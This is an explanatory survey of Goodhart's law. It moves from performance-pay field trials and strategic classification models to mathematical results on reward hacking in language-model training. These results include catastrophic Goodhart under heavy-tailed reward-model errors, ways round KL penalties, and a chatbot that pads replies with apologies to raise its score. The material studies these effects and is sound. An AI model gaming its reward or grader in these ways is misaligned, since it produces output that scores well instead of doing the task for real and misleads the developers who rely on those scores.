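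The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2 per cent and the defect rate by 72.4 per cent. The increase in the defect rate is relative; for example, a rise from 1.0 to 1.7 defects per hundred opportunities for error would be about that large. This is overoptimisation if the target trait is good workmanship, though an employer who cared mainly about volume might still have benefited.

Almost all of the effect came from factories that normally paid a fixed hourly wage. Their workers produced 29.0 per cent more under the bonus, and their defect rate nearly doubled. Where workers were already paid for each item (a basic piece rate), output rose by only 3.7 per cent and the increase in defects was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already working close to their limit. But the researchers did not randomly assign the basic pay systems, so other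 differences between the factories may have contributed.

Earlier experiments had found little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues think this is because participants knew that someone could check the quality of their work. In one of the same factories, Hossain and List had found no loss of quality from a bonus for output on tasks whose quality managers could observe. A trial with academic referees also fits this explanation. When an economics journal paid referees to meet a deadline, they sent in their reports sooner. The quality of their advice to the editor, who knew their names, did not suffer, but their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter.

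Piece rates can even improve quality. *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, by Alubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, sets out conditions under which paying by the item produces more and better work than a fixed wage, and supports the theory with laboratory and field experiments. The Chinese result is therefore best read as a finding about quantity bonuses when nobody can trace poor quality to the person responsible.

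### Surrogation

The factory workers knew that quality mattered and neglected it anyway. People can also lose sight of the difference between the measure and the goal, which accounting researchers call surrogation. For example, a manager who is told to improve customer satisfaction and receives a monthly survey score may come to think of the score as customer satisfaction.

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports laboratory experiments in which people played the role of managers. Participants paid on a single measure of a strategic goal showed more surrogation, the habit of treating a measure as the goal, than those paid on several measures of it. Using several measures may remind people that none of them is the goal. In a 2013 paper, the same researchers reported that people who had helped to choose a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. This result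 extends the earlier work but is not an independent replication.

Surrogation is a form of measure fixation, but it differs from knowingly gaming a measure. Someone who games a survey by begging customers for top marks knows that the customers are no happier. Someone who has surrogated may do the same thing and sincerely report that satisfaction has improved. Once they are no longer paid for the score, the first person has no further reason to chase it, but the second may carry on.

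The Kenyan schools seem to have been responding to the prizes, because in the year after the scheme ended, exam participation was no higher in the former prize schools than in the comparison schools. This is only indirect evidence, since nobody measured what the teachers thought the exams were for, and the teachers may have changed their minds when the prizes stopped. The remedy depends on whether people are gaming a measure or have misunderstood the goal, because closer inspection may deter gaming but won't correct a misunderstanding. A similar question arises with trained models, which may learn the trait itself or learn to produce whatever their grader scores highly.

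### Why learning rose in some trials but not others

In both Kenya and Andhra Pradesh, teachers came to school no more often but did more to prepare pupils for tests. In Andhra Pradesh, 30 per cent of teachers in the bonus schools said they had given practice tests, compared with 14 per cent in the other schools. But the tests in the two places differed. Most questions in the Andhra Pradesh tests were not multiple choice, and some were conceptual, so practising for them meant practising much of what a primary school should teach. The more of the target trait a measure covers, the less it matters that people are working towards the measure.

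The Rajasthan cameras recorded almost nothing about teaching, yet pupils still learned more, so coverage can't be the whole explanation. Attendance was a good proxy there because teachers' absence was the main problem. Teachers told the researchers that they spent little time preparing lessons, and once they were in the classroom, teaching took little extra effort. The same payment would probably have achieved less in a school where teachers always turned up but taught badly.

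The effort a shortcut takes seems to matter at least as much. A Kenyan school could raise its score by getting pupils to sit an exam, which was much easier than teaching them better. The Chinese workers could save time by taking less care. A teacher in Rajasthan who wanted to fake a full day had to gather eight children twice, five hours apart, and may have found it simpler to stay and teach.

Glewwe and colleagues also suggested that rewards for a whole school's average may be too weak to encourage anything but low-effort tactics. The Andhra Pradesh experiment partly tested this, with half of the bonus schools randomly assigned to a shared bonus and half to individual ones. After two years, individual bonuses had raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and shared ones by 0.15, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. Shared rewards can therefore work, at least in schools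 with about three teachers, but the Kenyan schools typically had 12.

Gaming can get worse over time as people discover shortcuts. Some Kenyan teachers did not fully realise until the first prize ceremony that absent pupils were lowering their marks. In the first year, the scheme's estimated effects on the district exams and the charity's exam were small and about the same size. They diverged only in the second year, but the charity had also changed its exam's format by then, which may explain part of the gap. But the factory workers did not need time to learn, since their defect rate rose during a single day of bonuses.

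A longer trial can also show whether a real improvement lasts. In Rajasthan, attendance was still 72 per cent in the camera schools after four years, compared with 61 per cent in the others. In Kenya, the advantage on the prize formula disappeared within a year. Muralidharan and Sundararaman caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the effects of almost all educational programmes seem to fade after the programmes end. But Glewwe and colleagues had already pointed out that gains from other programmes in the same part of Kenya did last.

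These comparisons are weaker evidence than the trials themselves. Each trial assigned the incentive to schools at random, but Kenya's narrow test and Andhra Pradesh's broad one were not randomly assigned. The places also differed in their pupils, their teachers and the size of the rewards. Performance pay does not always raise the proxy, either. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite trials in New York and Tennessee in which it had no effect on pupils' results.

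## Economic and game-theoretic models of agents who face a measure

The trials with teachers and factory workers show that rewarding people on a measure can raise it with or without improving the trait it is meant to track, but the trials differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. Economists and computer scientists instead build models that specify what a person can do, how much effort or money each action takes and what the measure detects, then work out which response would serve that person best. We can use such models to learn which conditions are enough to produce gaming, but not how common it is.

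### Paying for one task out of two

In economics, the principal is whoever sets the reward and the agent is whoever responds to it. Simple models give the agent a single task, so a stronger incentive just means more work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) lets the agent divide effort among several tasks. In one example, a teacher's pupils take a test of basic skills. The teacher can also encourage higher-order thinking, which the test does not cover.

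The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost. Effort produces a benefit for the principal and a measured result, which is effort plus random error. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate, α, for each unit of the measured result. The agent chooses the efforts that maximize pay minus personal cost. A risk-averse agent also wants compensation for the random error in its pay, so a higher α costs the principal more.

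If the test measures basic skills without error and nothing measures higher-order skills, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the marginal benefits of effort on basic and higher-order skills. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. C₂₂ is how quickly the marginal cost of effort on higher-order skills rises as the teacher does more. Error in the test moves the rate closer to zero.

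Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ equal 1. If the two kinds of teaching don't compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is 0 and the school should pay for basic skills at their full value of 1. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the best rate falls to 0.5. If higher-order skills are also worth three times as much, it falls to −0.5, so the school would ideally fine teachers for good test results. But teachers could easily lower their pupils' scores on purpose, so the best practical choice is no bonus, even though the test is perfectly reliable. When one kind of teaching makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate is above 1.

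In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result, a homeowner hiring a builder for a renovation can check whether the work finishes on time, but can't write a contract that measures courtesy or attention to detail. The model assumes that effort moves freely between the two, that a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing, and that builders will do some work without a bonus. Under these assumptions, if there is any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all their effort into finishing on time and the job is worthless. Under a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. The fixed fee is therefore best, even when the builder doesn't mind risk.

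Few real builders would abandon all care for a small bonus, and if they shift effort between tasks less freely, a weak bonus may be better than none. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that home-renovation contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. They also acknowledged that homeowners may avoid these clauses because they often change the design midway, which would void any deadline.

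The Chinese factory trial fits the model, since workers paid for quantity took less care over quality that nobody could trace to them. In Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, pupils in the bonus schools also did better in the subjects that earned no bonus, so the scheme does not seem to have drawn much effort away from those subjects. The model can accommodate both results if C₁₂ is high in the factories and near zero or negative in the schools, so it is hard to refute unless someone measures C₁₂ beforehand.

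Besides weakening incentive pay, the principal in the model can split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weaker ones.

### Measures with the wrong weights

A measure can cover every task and still give some of them the wrong weight. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Risk comes from random error, while distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and those that raise the value the principal cares about.

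Suppose a teacher can explain the subject or drill exam tricks. An hour of explaining adds 2 units of learning, and an hour of drilling removes 1 because it bores the pupils, so the true weights are f = (2, −1). The test has its own weights, g, and the school pays the teacher b for each point. If e hours of either activity cost the teacher the equivalent of e²/2 in pay, the teacher keeps adding hours until the next one costs as much as it earns. The teacher therefore spends b × g hours on the two activities, whatever the true weights are.

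| | Test with weights (3, 1) | Test with weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of explaining | 3b | b |
| Hours of drilling | b | 3b |
| Change in test score | +10b | +10b |
| Change in learning | +5b | −b |

The change in learning is b times f·g, the sum of the products of the corresponding weights. For the first test, f·g is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and for the second it is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. A stronger incentive therefore raises learning under the first test and lowers it under the second. The test score rises by the same amount under both, so a school that looked only at scores would think the two schemes equally successful.

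Even with the better test, incentives can be too strong. The teacher's effort costs 5b² in total. If one unit of learning is worth one unit of that cost, the net gain is 5b − 5b², which is largest at b = 1/2 and falls to zero at b = 1.

In this example, learning either keeps rising or keeps falling as the incentive grows, because every effect is proportional to effort. A rise followed by a fall, as with the chatbot's apologies, requires the effect of extra effort to change as effort increases. The third apology pleased the panel slightly, but six apologies with no explanation annoyed it.

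A measure can track learning closely before the school ties pay to it and still have bad weights. If family background accounts for most of the differences between pupils, it may raise both scores and learning, so the two are strongly correlated under either test. That correlation comes from differences that no teacher chose. The product f·g concerns what happens when teachers deliberately change what they do, and the old data may be little help in estimating it. Developers face the same problem with learned classifiers, which they fit to correlations in labelled examples.

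### Publishing a classifier to people who can respond

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) brought this problem into machine learning. It starts from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects. Contestant sees the classifier and may change their features before Jury applies it, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2 and turns a rejection into an acceptance. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for Contestant's original features.

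In an invented example, a school wants children from homes that have at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.02 units. A family will buy up to 99 books to get in, but not 100. If the school sets its cut-off at 100, any family with at least one book can reach it. If the school sets the cut-off at 199, only families that started with at least 100 will reach it. The school then sorts everyone correctly, but a family that started with 100 books has to buy another 99 for no educational purpose.

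Hardt and colleagues proved that such a shifted cut-off works for a broad class of costs, which they call separable. In the simplest case, the cost of a change is the difference in price between the new features and the old ones. Their algorithm learns from labelled examples and can get as close as desired to the best achievable accuracy. In other settings, even the best achievable accuracy may be poor. For example, if rich families could buy books at half price, no single cut-off would sort both rich and poor families correctly.

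For general cost functions, even finding a classifier close to the best is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient algorithm can always find even a local optimum (a classifier that no small adjustment would improve) unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them labelled as spam. They assigned a cost to changing each of 15 features. For example, removing a web link costs a spammer revenue, because the link may be the point of the message, while adding words costs almost nothing. Their classifier beat a standard one once spammers did even a little gaming, and still did when the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong costs. But they calculated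 the spammers' responses rather than observing real ones, so the test doesn't show whether spammers behave as the model assumes.

A designer could instead keep the classifier secret. Hardt and colleagues did not consider this a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. Bevan and Hood proposed a more limited version for English hospitals, withholding only some details of the assessment until it was over. Uncertainty about which task will count can discourage risk-averse people from gaming, but it also exposes them to more risk.

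Training a language model resembles this game in some ways. Many rounds of scoring push the policy towards high-scoring replies, even if it has no access to the classifier's inner workings. A KL penalty acts a little like Contestant's cost function, since it penalises replies that the starting model would rarely have written. But the penalty depends on how unusual a reply is, not on how bad it is, so a string of apologies and an exceptionally considerate reply could carry the same penalty.

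Jury and a developer also have different aims. Jury tries to recover what Contestant was like before the change, so every change in this game is either harmless or a nuisance, whereas a developer trains a model in order to change it.

### Effort that improves and effort that games

Koretz, who studied score inflation in schools, listed seven ways teachers prepare pupils for a test: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes testing want the first three. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) quote this list in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* and ask when evaluators can get the kinds of effort they want without the others.

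In their model, the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among actions, and the evaluator sees only the features those actions produce. For example, a teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark. A student can raise both by studying, or raise only one by cheating on the test or copying homework answers.

Suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks to the test and 2 to the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster than studying does, but if the test and homework count equally, an hour of study adds 2 marks to the final grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. If marks rise in proportion to effort, studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade.

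If an hour of study added only 1 mark to each score, no weighting would get a student to study, because the student could replace that hour with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 20 minutes left over.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if the agent can replace the wanted effort with a mixture of activities that takes less total effort and does at least as well on every feature, no scoring rule that rewards higher feature values, however complicated, can induce the wanted effort. They also proved that if no such replacement exists, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough, provided the evaluator chooses the right weights.

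A second measure is therefore useful when real improvement raises both measures and each trick raises only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a review site that ranks restaurants by both ratings and number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both numbers. In the chatbot example, a second classifier that gave points for explanations would make the six-apology reply less attractive, unless some easily added phrase satisfied both classifiers.

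These results assume that the evaluator knows how each action affects each feature and that the agent finds the best response. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by studying people who may not fully understand the classifier or how their features affect one another.

### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the evaluator knows which actions are worth encouraging. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argued that finding this out is a causal problem. They call a person's response to a classifier improvement if it raises the target trait, and gaming if it changes the classifier's prediction but not the trait. They say a classifier encourages improvement if people's responses raise the average level of the trait,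 and gaming otherwise.

This definition is coarse. When the chatbot went from one apology to three, it pleased the panel slightly, so Miller and colleagues would count the change as improvement even though most of the gain was score inflation.

Their main example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and help to write. Applicants respond by contributing more. The company has encouraged improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but only gaming if good programmers just tend to contribute more. Past records of applicants could look the same in either case.

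A classifier can encourage people to improve a trait even if it uses features that don't cause that trait. An exam mark is mainly an effect of knowledge, yet an exam still leads pupils to learn if studying is the easiest way to get a good mark. Miller and colleagues constructed a mathematical example in which a classifier used only a non-causal feature. People still improved, because changing that feature together with a causal one was easier than changing it alone.

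They then proved that reliably designing incentives for improvement requires solving a causal problem. Their argument uses a hypothetical procedure that takes data and the cost of each change, and either returns a classifier that makes people improve or reports that none exists. To learn whether contributing causes skill or skill causes contributing, we can set the costs so that people can change only their contributions. The procedure can then find a suitable classifier only if contributing causes skill. Its answer therefore reveals the direction of causation, which observational data in general cannot.

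The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average, which holds for many standard models but not all. Miller and colleagues also stressed that their theorem does not rule out good incentives, since people can discover causes through experiments. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes later methods that learn from people's responses while a system is in use, or treat the publication of different classifiers as a natural experiment. These methods had covered only numerical predictions, not decisions to accept or reject.

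For a chatbot, a basic experiment of this kind is easy to run. To test the effect of apologies, a developer can add one to a reply, leave the rest unchanged and ask a panel to compare the two versions. However, developers can test only the features they have thought to examine.

Whether a change counts as improvement also depends on who is judging. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a tool for assessing risk in child welfare. Because the score depended partly on a family's past use of public services, parents might avoid food stamps or public housing to keep it low. This could leave their children worse off, although the parents have not tricked anyone.

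### Replacing a measure or retraining the classifier

The designers in these models know beforehand what agents can do. In 2003 the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied designers who have to learn this by watching the agents. An organisation adopts a measure, agents find ways to game it, the organisation notices and revises the measure, and the agents begin learning how to game the new version. They examined a federal job-training programme in the United States that judged its local agencies partly on whether trainees had jobs when they left. Agencies had some choice over when to record a trainee as having left, and could use it to improve their figures.

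A new measure may therefore look better than the old one partly because nobody has yet learned to game it. The first year of the Kenyan prize scheme may be an example.

The equivalent repair for a learned classifier is to retrain it on data from people who have adapted to it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this as part of a wider problem in which predictions change the outcomes they are meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their model, the data depend on the classifier in use. People respond to the current classifier, the bank fits a new one to the resulting data, and people respond to that.

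Retraining may eventually reach a stable classifier, one that further retraining would leave unchanged. This need not be the optimal classifier, the one with the lowest error on the population it creates. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose a feature shifts the chance of heads by 0.2 plus one-fifth of the shift the model predicts. A model that starts by predicting a shift of 0.2 will move to 0.24 after one round of retraining, then to 0.248, and will settle at 0.25. But predicting about 0.33 gives a lower average squared error because, although it overstates the shift, it makes the outcomes less random and so easier to predict.

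Repeated retraining does not always settle on a stable model. In another example from the same paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one-half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each round of retraining fits the last outcome perfectly and reverses the next one, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A bank could get into a similar loop if it drops a feature that applicants manipulate, then restores it once they stop and the feature is informative again.

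Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the population does not react too strongly to small changes in the model. The exact condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the population moves per unit change in the model's parameters, γ measures how steeply the training error curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of that error can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. They also proved that the stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small.

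Strategic classification is a special case, so the same guarantee covers a bank that keeps retraining its credit-scoring model on applicants who game it. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) uses a simulated credit-scoring task to suggest why this can work. Intuitively, the retrained model learns to rely less on features applicants can manipulate and more on the others.

However, a stable classifier doesn't necessarily encourage improvement. In their credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues assume that manipulation has no effect on whether people repay, so retraining can restore the bank's accuracy without making anyone more creditworthy. They also assume that the same classifier always produces the same population. This assumption would often fail when each round of training starts from the previous round's language model, because the model's replies depend on earlier classifiers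 as well as the current one. Their convergence proof therefore doesn't directly apply when developers retrain the policy and the reward model in turn.

### A general theory of proxy failure

In 2023 Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza proposed a theory to cover all such cases, including some that involve no people, in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*). In their theory, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. They argue that if the proxy is imperfect, the rewards create pressure that tends to make it a worse guide to the goal.

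In Hanoi under French rule, officials paid a bounty for rats' tails, and people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Biology offers a similar example. If peahens judge a mate's health by his tail, males with larger tails leave more offspring, even if the tails exaggerate their health. Neither the peahen nor the peacock needs to understand the arrangement, so the theory also applies to training models.

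In the theory, proxy failure is a risk but not inevitable, and the simpler models show why. The test with weights (3, 1) is an imperfect proxy for learning, but stronger incentives still raised learning. A general account of the pressure is not enough to predict whether a particular proxy will fail. We also need to know what agents can do and how much effort it takes them.

In one of the replies printed alongside the article, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argued that a diverse and changing pool of agents protects against proxy failure. Diversity could slow the spread of any one way of gaming the proxy. But if success still depends on one proxy, the agents that exploit it best should gradually crowd out the rest.

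Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers objected that the theory leaves out deliberate misunderstanding. A person may know what someone wants and still choose a convenient reading of the request. The Texarkana contractors came close to this when they defended themselves by citing the wording of their contract. A clearer contract would help someone who had honestly misread the goal, but someone who had understood it might look for another loophole.

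## Mathematical results on optimising an imperfect score

The economic models start with someone who wants a reward and works out how to get it. But a score can misrepresent a trait even when nobody is trying to raise the score. Suppose a thousand people wrote refund replies before anyone built a politeness classifier, and a shop now picks the reply that the classifier scores highest. None of the writers could have been gaming the score, but the chosen reply will still probably be less polite than its score suggests, because a reply is more likely to come top if the classifier happens to overrate it.

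### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can weaken its relationship with the goal. The examples in the table apply these four ways to classifiers.

| Kind | What separates the score from the trait | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The top-scoring reply out of a thousand is partly good and partly overrated |
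| Extremal | Very high scores lie outside the range in which the relationship held | A classifier learns that longer answers are better from data with no extremely long ones |
| Causal | Someone changes a feature that accompanies the trait without producing it | Informative answers tend to be long, so a policy learns to add padding |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the measure | An advertiser floods the web with courteous sales text, expecting a developer to choose training data with a politeness classifier |

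Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a regulator keeps only the options that score above a threshold, as a filter does. Extremal effects can arise because the fitted rule was too simple, like a straight line fitted to the first part of a curve. They can also arise because the relationship between the score and the goal changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

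Causal effects require an intervention. Choosing the longest of several existing answers may well yield an informative one, because length and information are correlated in those answers. But a policy that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without adding information. Gao and colleagues expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their experiments.

### Why independent noise never lowers the trait

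The regressional case can be solved exactly. Let the score S be the trait T plus an error N, where T and N are independent and normally distributed with the same variance.

If an output scores 3 points above average, its trait and error together account for those 3 points. Because the two have the same distribution, each contributes 1.5 on average. The expected trait is therefore 1.5 above average, half as far above average as the score.

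If the variances differ, the expected trait of an output with score s is

E[T | S = s] = E[T] + (s − E[S]) × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(N))

This follows from splitting the trait T into b times the score S and a remainder, with b chosen so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the score. The error is independent of the trait, so the covariance of trait and score is Var(T), and b must equal Var(T) / Var(S). If the trait and error are normally distributed, the remainder is also independent of the score, so the score changes the expected trait only through b × S. If the error has three times the variance of the trait, b is 1/4, and a score 3 above average implies an expected trait 0.75 above average.

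Since b lies between 0 and 1, the expected trait rises with the score but by less. This gap, called score inflation, grows at a constant rate as the score rises, so noise reduces the benefit of selection but never makes selection harmful. If the trait and the noise each have variance 1, best-of-1,000 sampling picks an output whose score is about 4.6 above average and whose trait is about 2.3 above average. A perfect classifier would pick one with a trait about 3.2 above average.

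*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule, the source of the formula above, to work out how far to mark down a high score. The correction makes the shop's expectation realistic, but the top-scoring reply is still its best choice. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Gao and colleagues concluded that noise of this kind could not be the only problem in their experiments, because the gold-standard score eventually fell. They attributed most of the fall to extremal effects, of which the chatbot's six apologies are another example.

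### Errors that depend on the trait

A fall is also possible when the error is normally distributed with a mean of zero, if its spread depends on the trait. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the trait is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of outputs within 1 point of the mean, and scores all other outputs perfectly.

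On these assumptions, outputs that score at least 1 have an average trait of 0.74, while those that score at least 3 average 0.34. An output can reach 3 because it is exceptionally good or because it is mediocre and the classifier overrates it by chance, and the second case is about 37 times as common. Raising the required score from 1 to 3 therefore makes the selected outputs worse on average, even though the classifier is unbiased at every level of the trait.

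A real classifier could have a similar weakness if it judged clear cases well and borderline ones erratically. A developer would need to know how large its errors are for different kinds of output, because testing only whether they average out to zero would not reveal the problem.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. A single extreme value can dominate the sum of several heavy-tailed values, which rarely happens with a normal distribution.

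Suppose first that the developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, that the error in the score is independent of the trait, and that the error's distribution has a sufficiently heavier tail than the trait's. At a moderate threshold, the outputs that pass have more of the trait than average. As the threshold rises, a very large error becomes by far the most likely reason for an output to pass, so the average level of the trait among the selected outputs falls back towards the average for all outputs.

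Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that the optimisation has achieved nothing. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) instead calls the effect catastrophic when the expected goal falls without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed the same sum of goal and error in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They found that if both have power-law tails and the error's is thicker, the goal and the measure are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

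A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, may not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

The proof slightly increases the probability of very high-scoring answers. Raising the probability of answers scoring above a high threshold t to c/t makes them contribute at least c to the average score, however large t is. The resulting KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

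The table shows the calculation for c = 10. In the power-law column, the starting model exceeds a score of x with probability 1/x³. In the exponential column, which is light-tailed, the probability is e^−x.

| Minimum score of the favoured answers | Share of the new policy's answers | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
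| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row of the power-law case, 99,999 answers in 100,000 come from almost the same distribution as before. The average score has risen by at least about 10, but a KL penalty for the change would be very small. If the high scores come from errors and the trait is light-tailed, the trait's average hardly changes.

The result is much better when the error has light tails and is independent of the trait. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(S/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Because the score S is the trait T plus the error N, this factor splits into e^(T/β) times e^(N/β). When T and N are independent, the error's factor doesn't affect how the trait is distributed, so the policy favours good answers as strongly as if the classifier made no errors. Kwa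 and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, weakening the penalty can raise the trait's average without limit if the trait itself has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal. Results for random strings of tokens (words and fragments of words) were less clear for one of the models, and an automated search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and was extremely unlikely under the starting model. Using it for 1 per cent of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 from the starting model. They could not search every possible string, but these reward models do not seem to have the errors that the theorem requires.

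Kwa and colleagues think the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments most likely happened because error and trait were not independent, so that answers the reward model overrated were also bad in other ways. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails than the ones Kwa and colleagues tested.

Capping the score would rule out heavy tails, but it can introduce a new flaw. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, which would have no incentive to increase gains or limit losses beyond the cap. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead changes the penalty to one based on χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the ratio between new and old probabilities rather than its logarithm. In the power-law example, the χ² divergence would rise from about 100,000 in the middle row to 100 million in the bottom one, so this penalty would strongly discourage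 the trick. The paper proves that if the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the starting policy, optimising with such a penalty, applied to the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes there, improves the true reward.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether an imperfect proxy can ever be completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising its score can never reduce the true reward.

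Their introductory example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen can create ties but never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer those two rooms clean.

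This robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms, whereas the probabilities with which a language model chooses its answers can vary continuously. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the available policies include all small variations around some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. Any proxy is also unhackable if the true reward gives every policy the same score. The theorem assumes finite numbers of situations and actions, but nothing about how actions change the situation.

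A classifier that ranks every individual reply correctly can still give the worse of two policies a higher average score. Suppose three replies are worth 0, 1 and 2 to customers, and the classifier scores them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle reply averages 1 on both scales. A policy that gives the best reply 40 per cent of the time and the worst reply 60 per cent of the time averages 1.2 on the classifier's scale but only 0.8 for customers. The second policy scores higher because the classifier overvalues the best reply.

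The general proof uses the fact that a policy's average score is a sum weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. With three replies, the possible policies form a triangle. Policies with equal true reward lie on parallel lines across it, and policies with equal proxy score also lie on parallel lines. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, they cross, and near any crossing inside the triangle there are policies with a higher proxy score and a lower true reward than the policy at the crossing. If they run in the same direction, the two scores rank policies either in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.

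Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite list of policies has some non-trivial unhackable proxy, though the proxy may have to ignore some real differences between policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails if the policies all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action. Along a line, any two non-trivial scores either agree on the order of every pair of policies or disagree on every pair.

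Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". They recommended training in a controlled setting and checking the resulting policy before using it. Their conclusion is too strong if it means that optimisation will do harm. In the three-reply example, a policy that maximises the classifier's score always gives the best reply, which is also what customers want.

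They admitted that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. A dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, though training is unlikely to find that policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related objection that we can't tell from a proxy's hackability whether the resulting policy does good or harm.

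### The geometry of the turning point

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used the same geometry to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. They represented each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Training on a proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side of the shape, then along that side.

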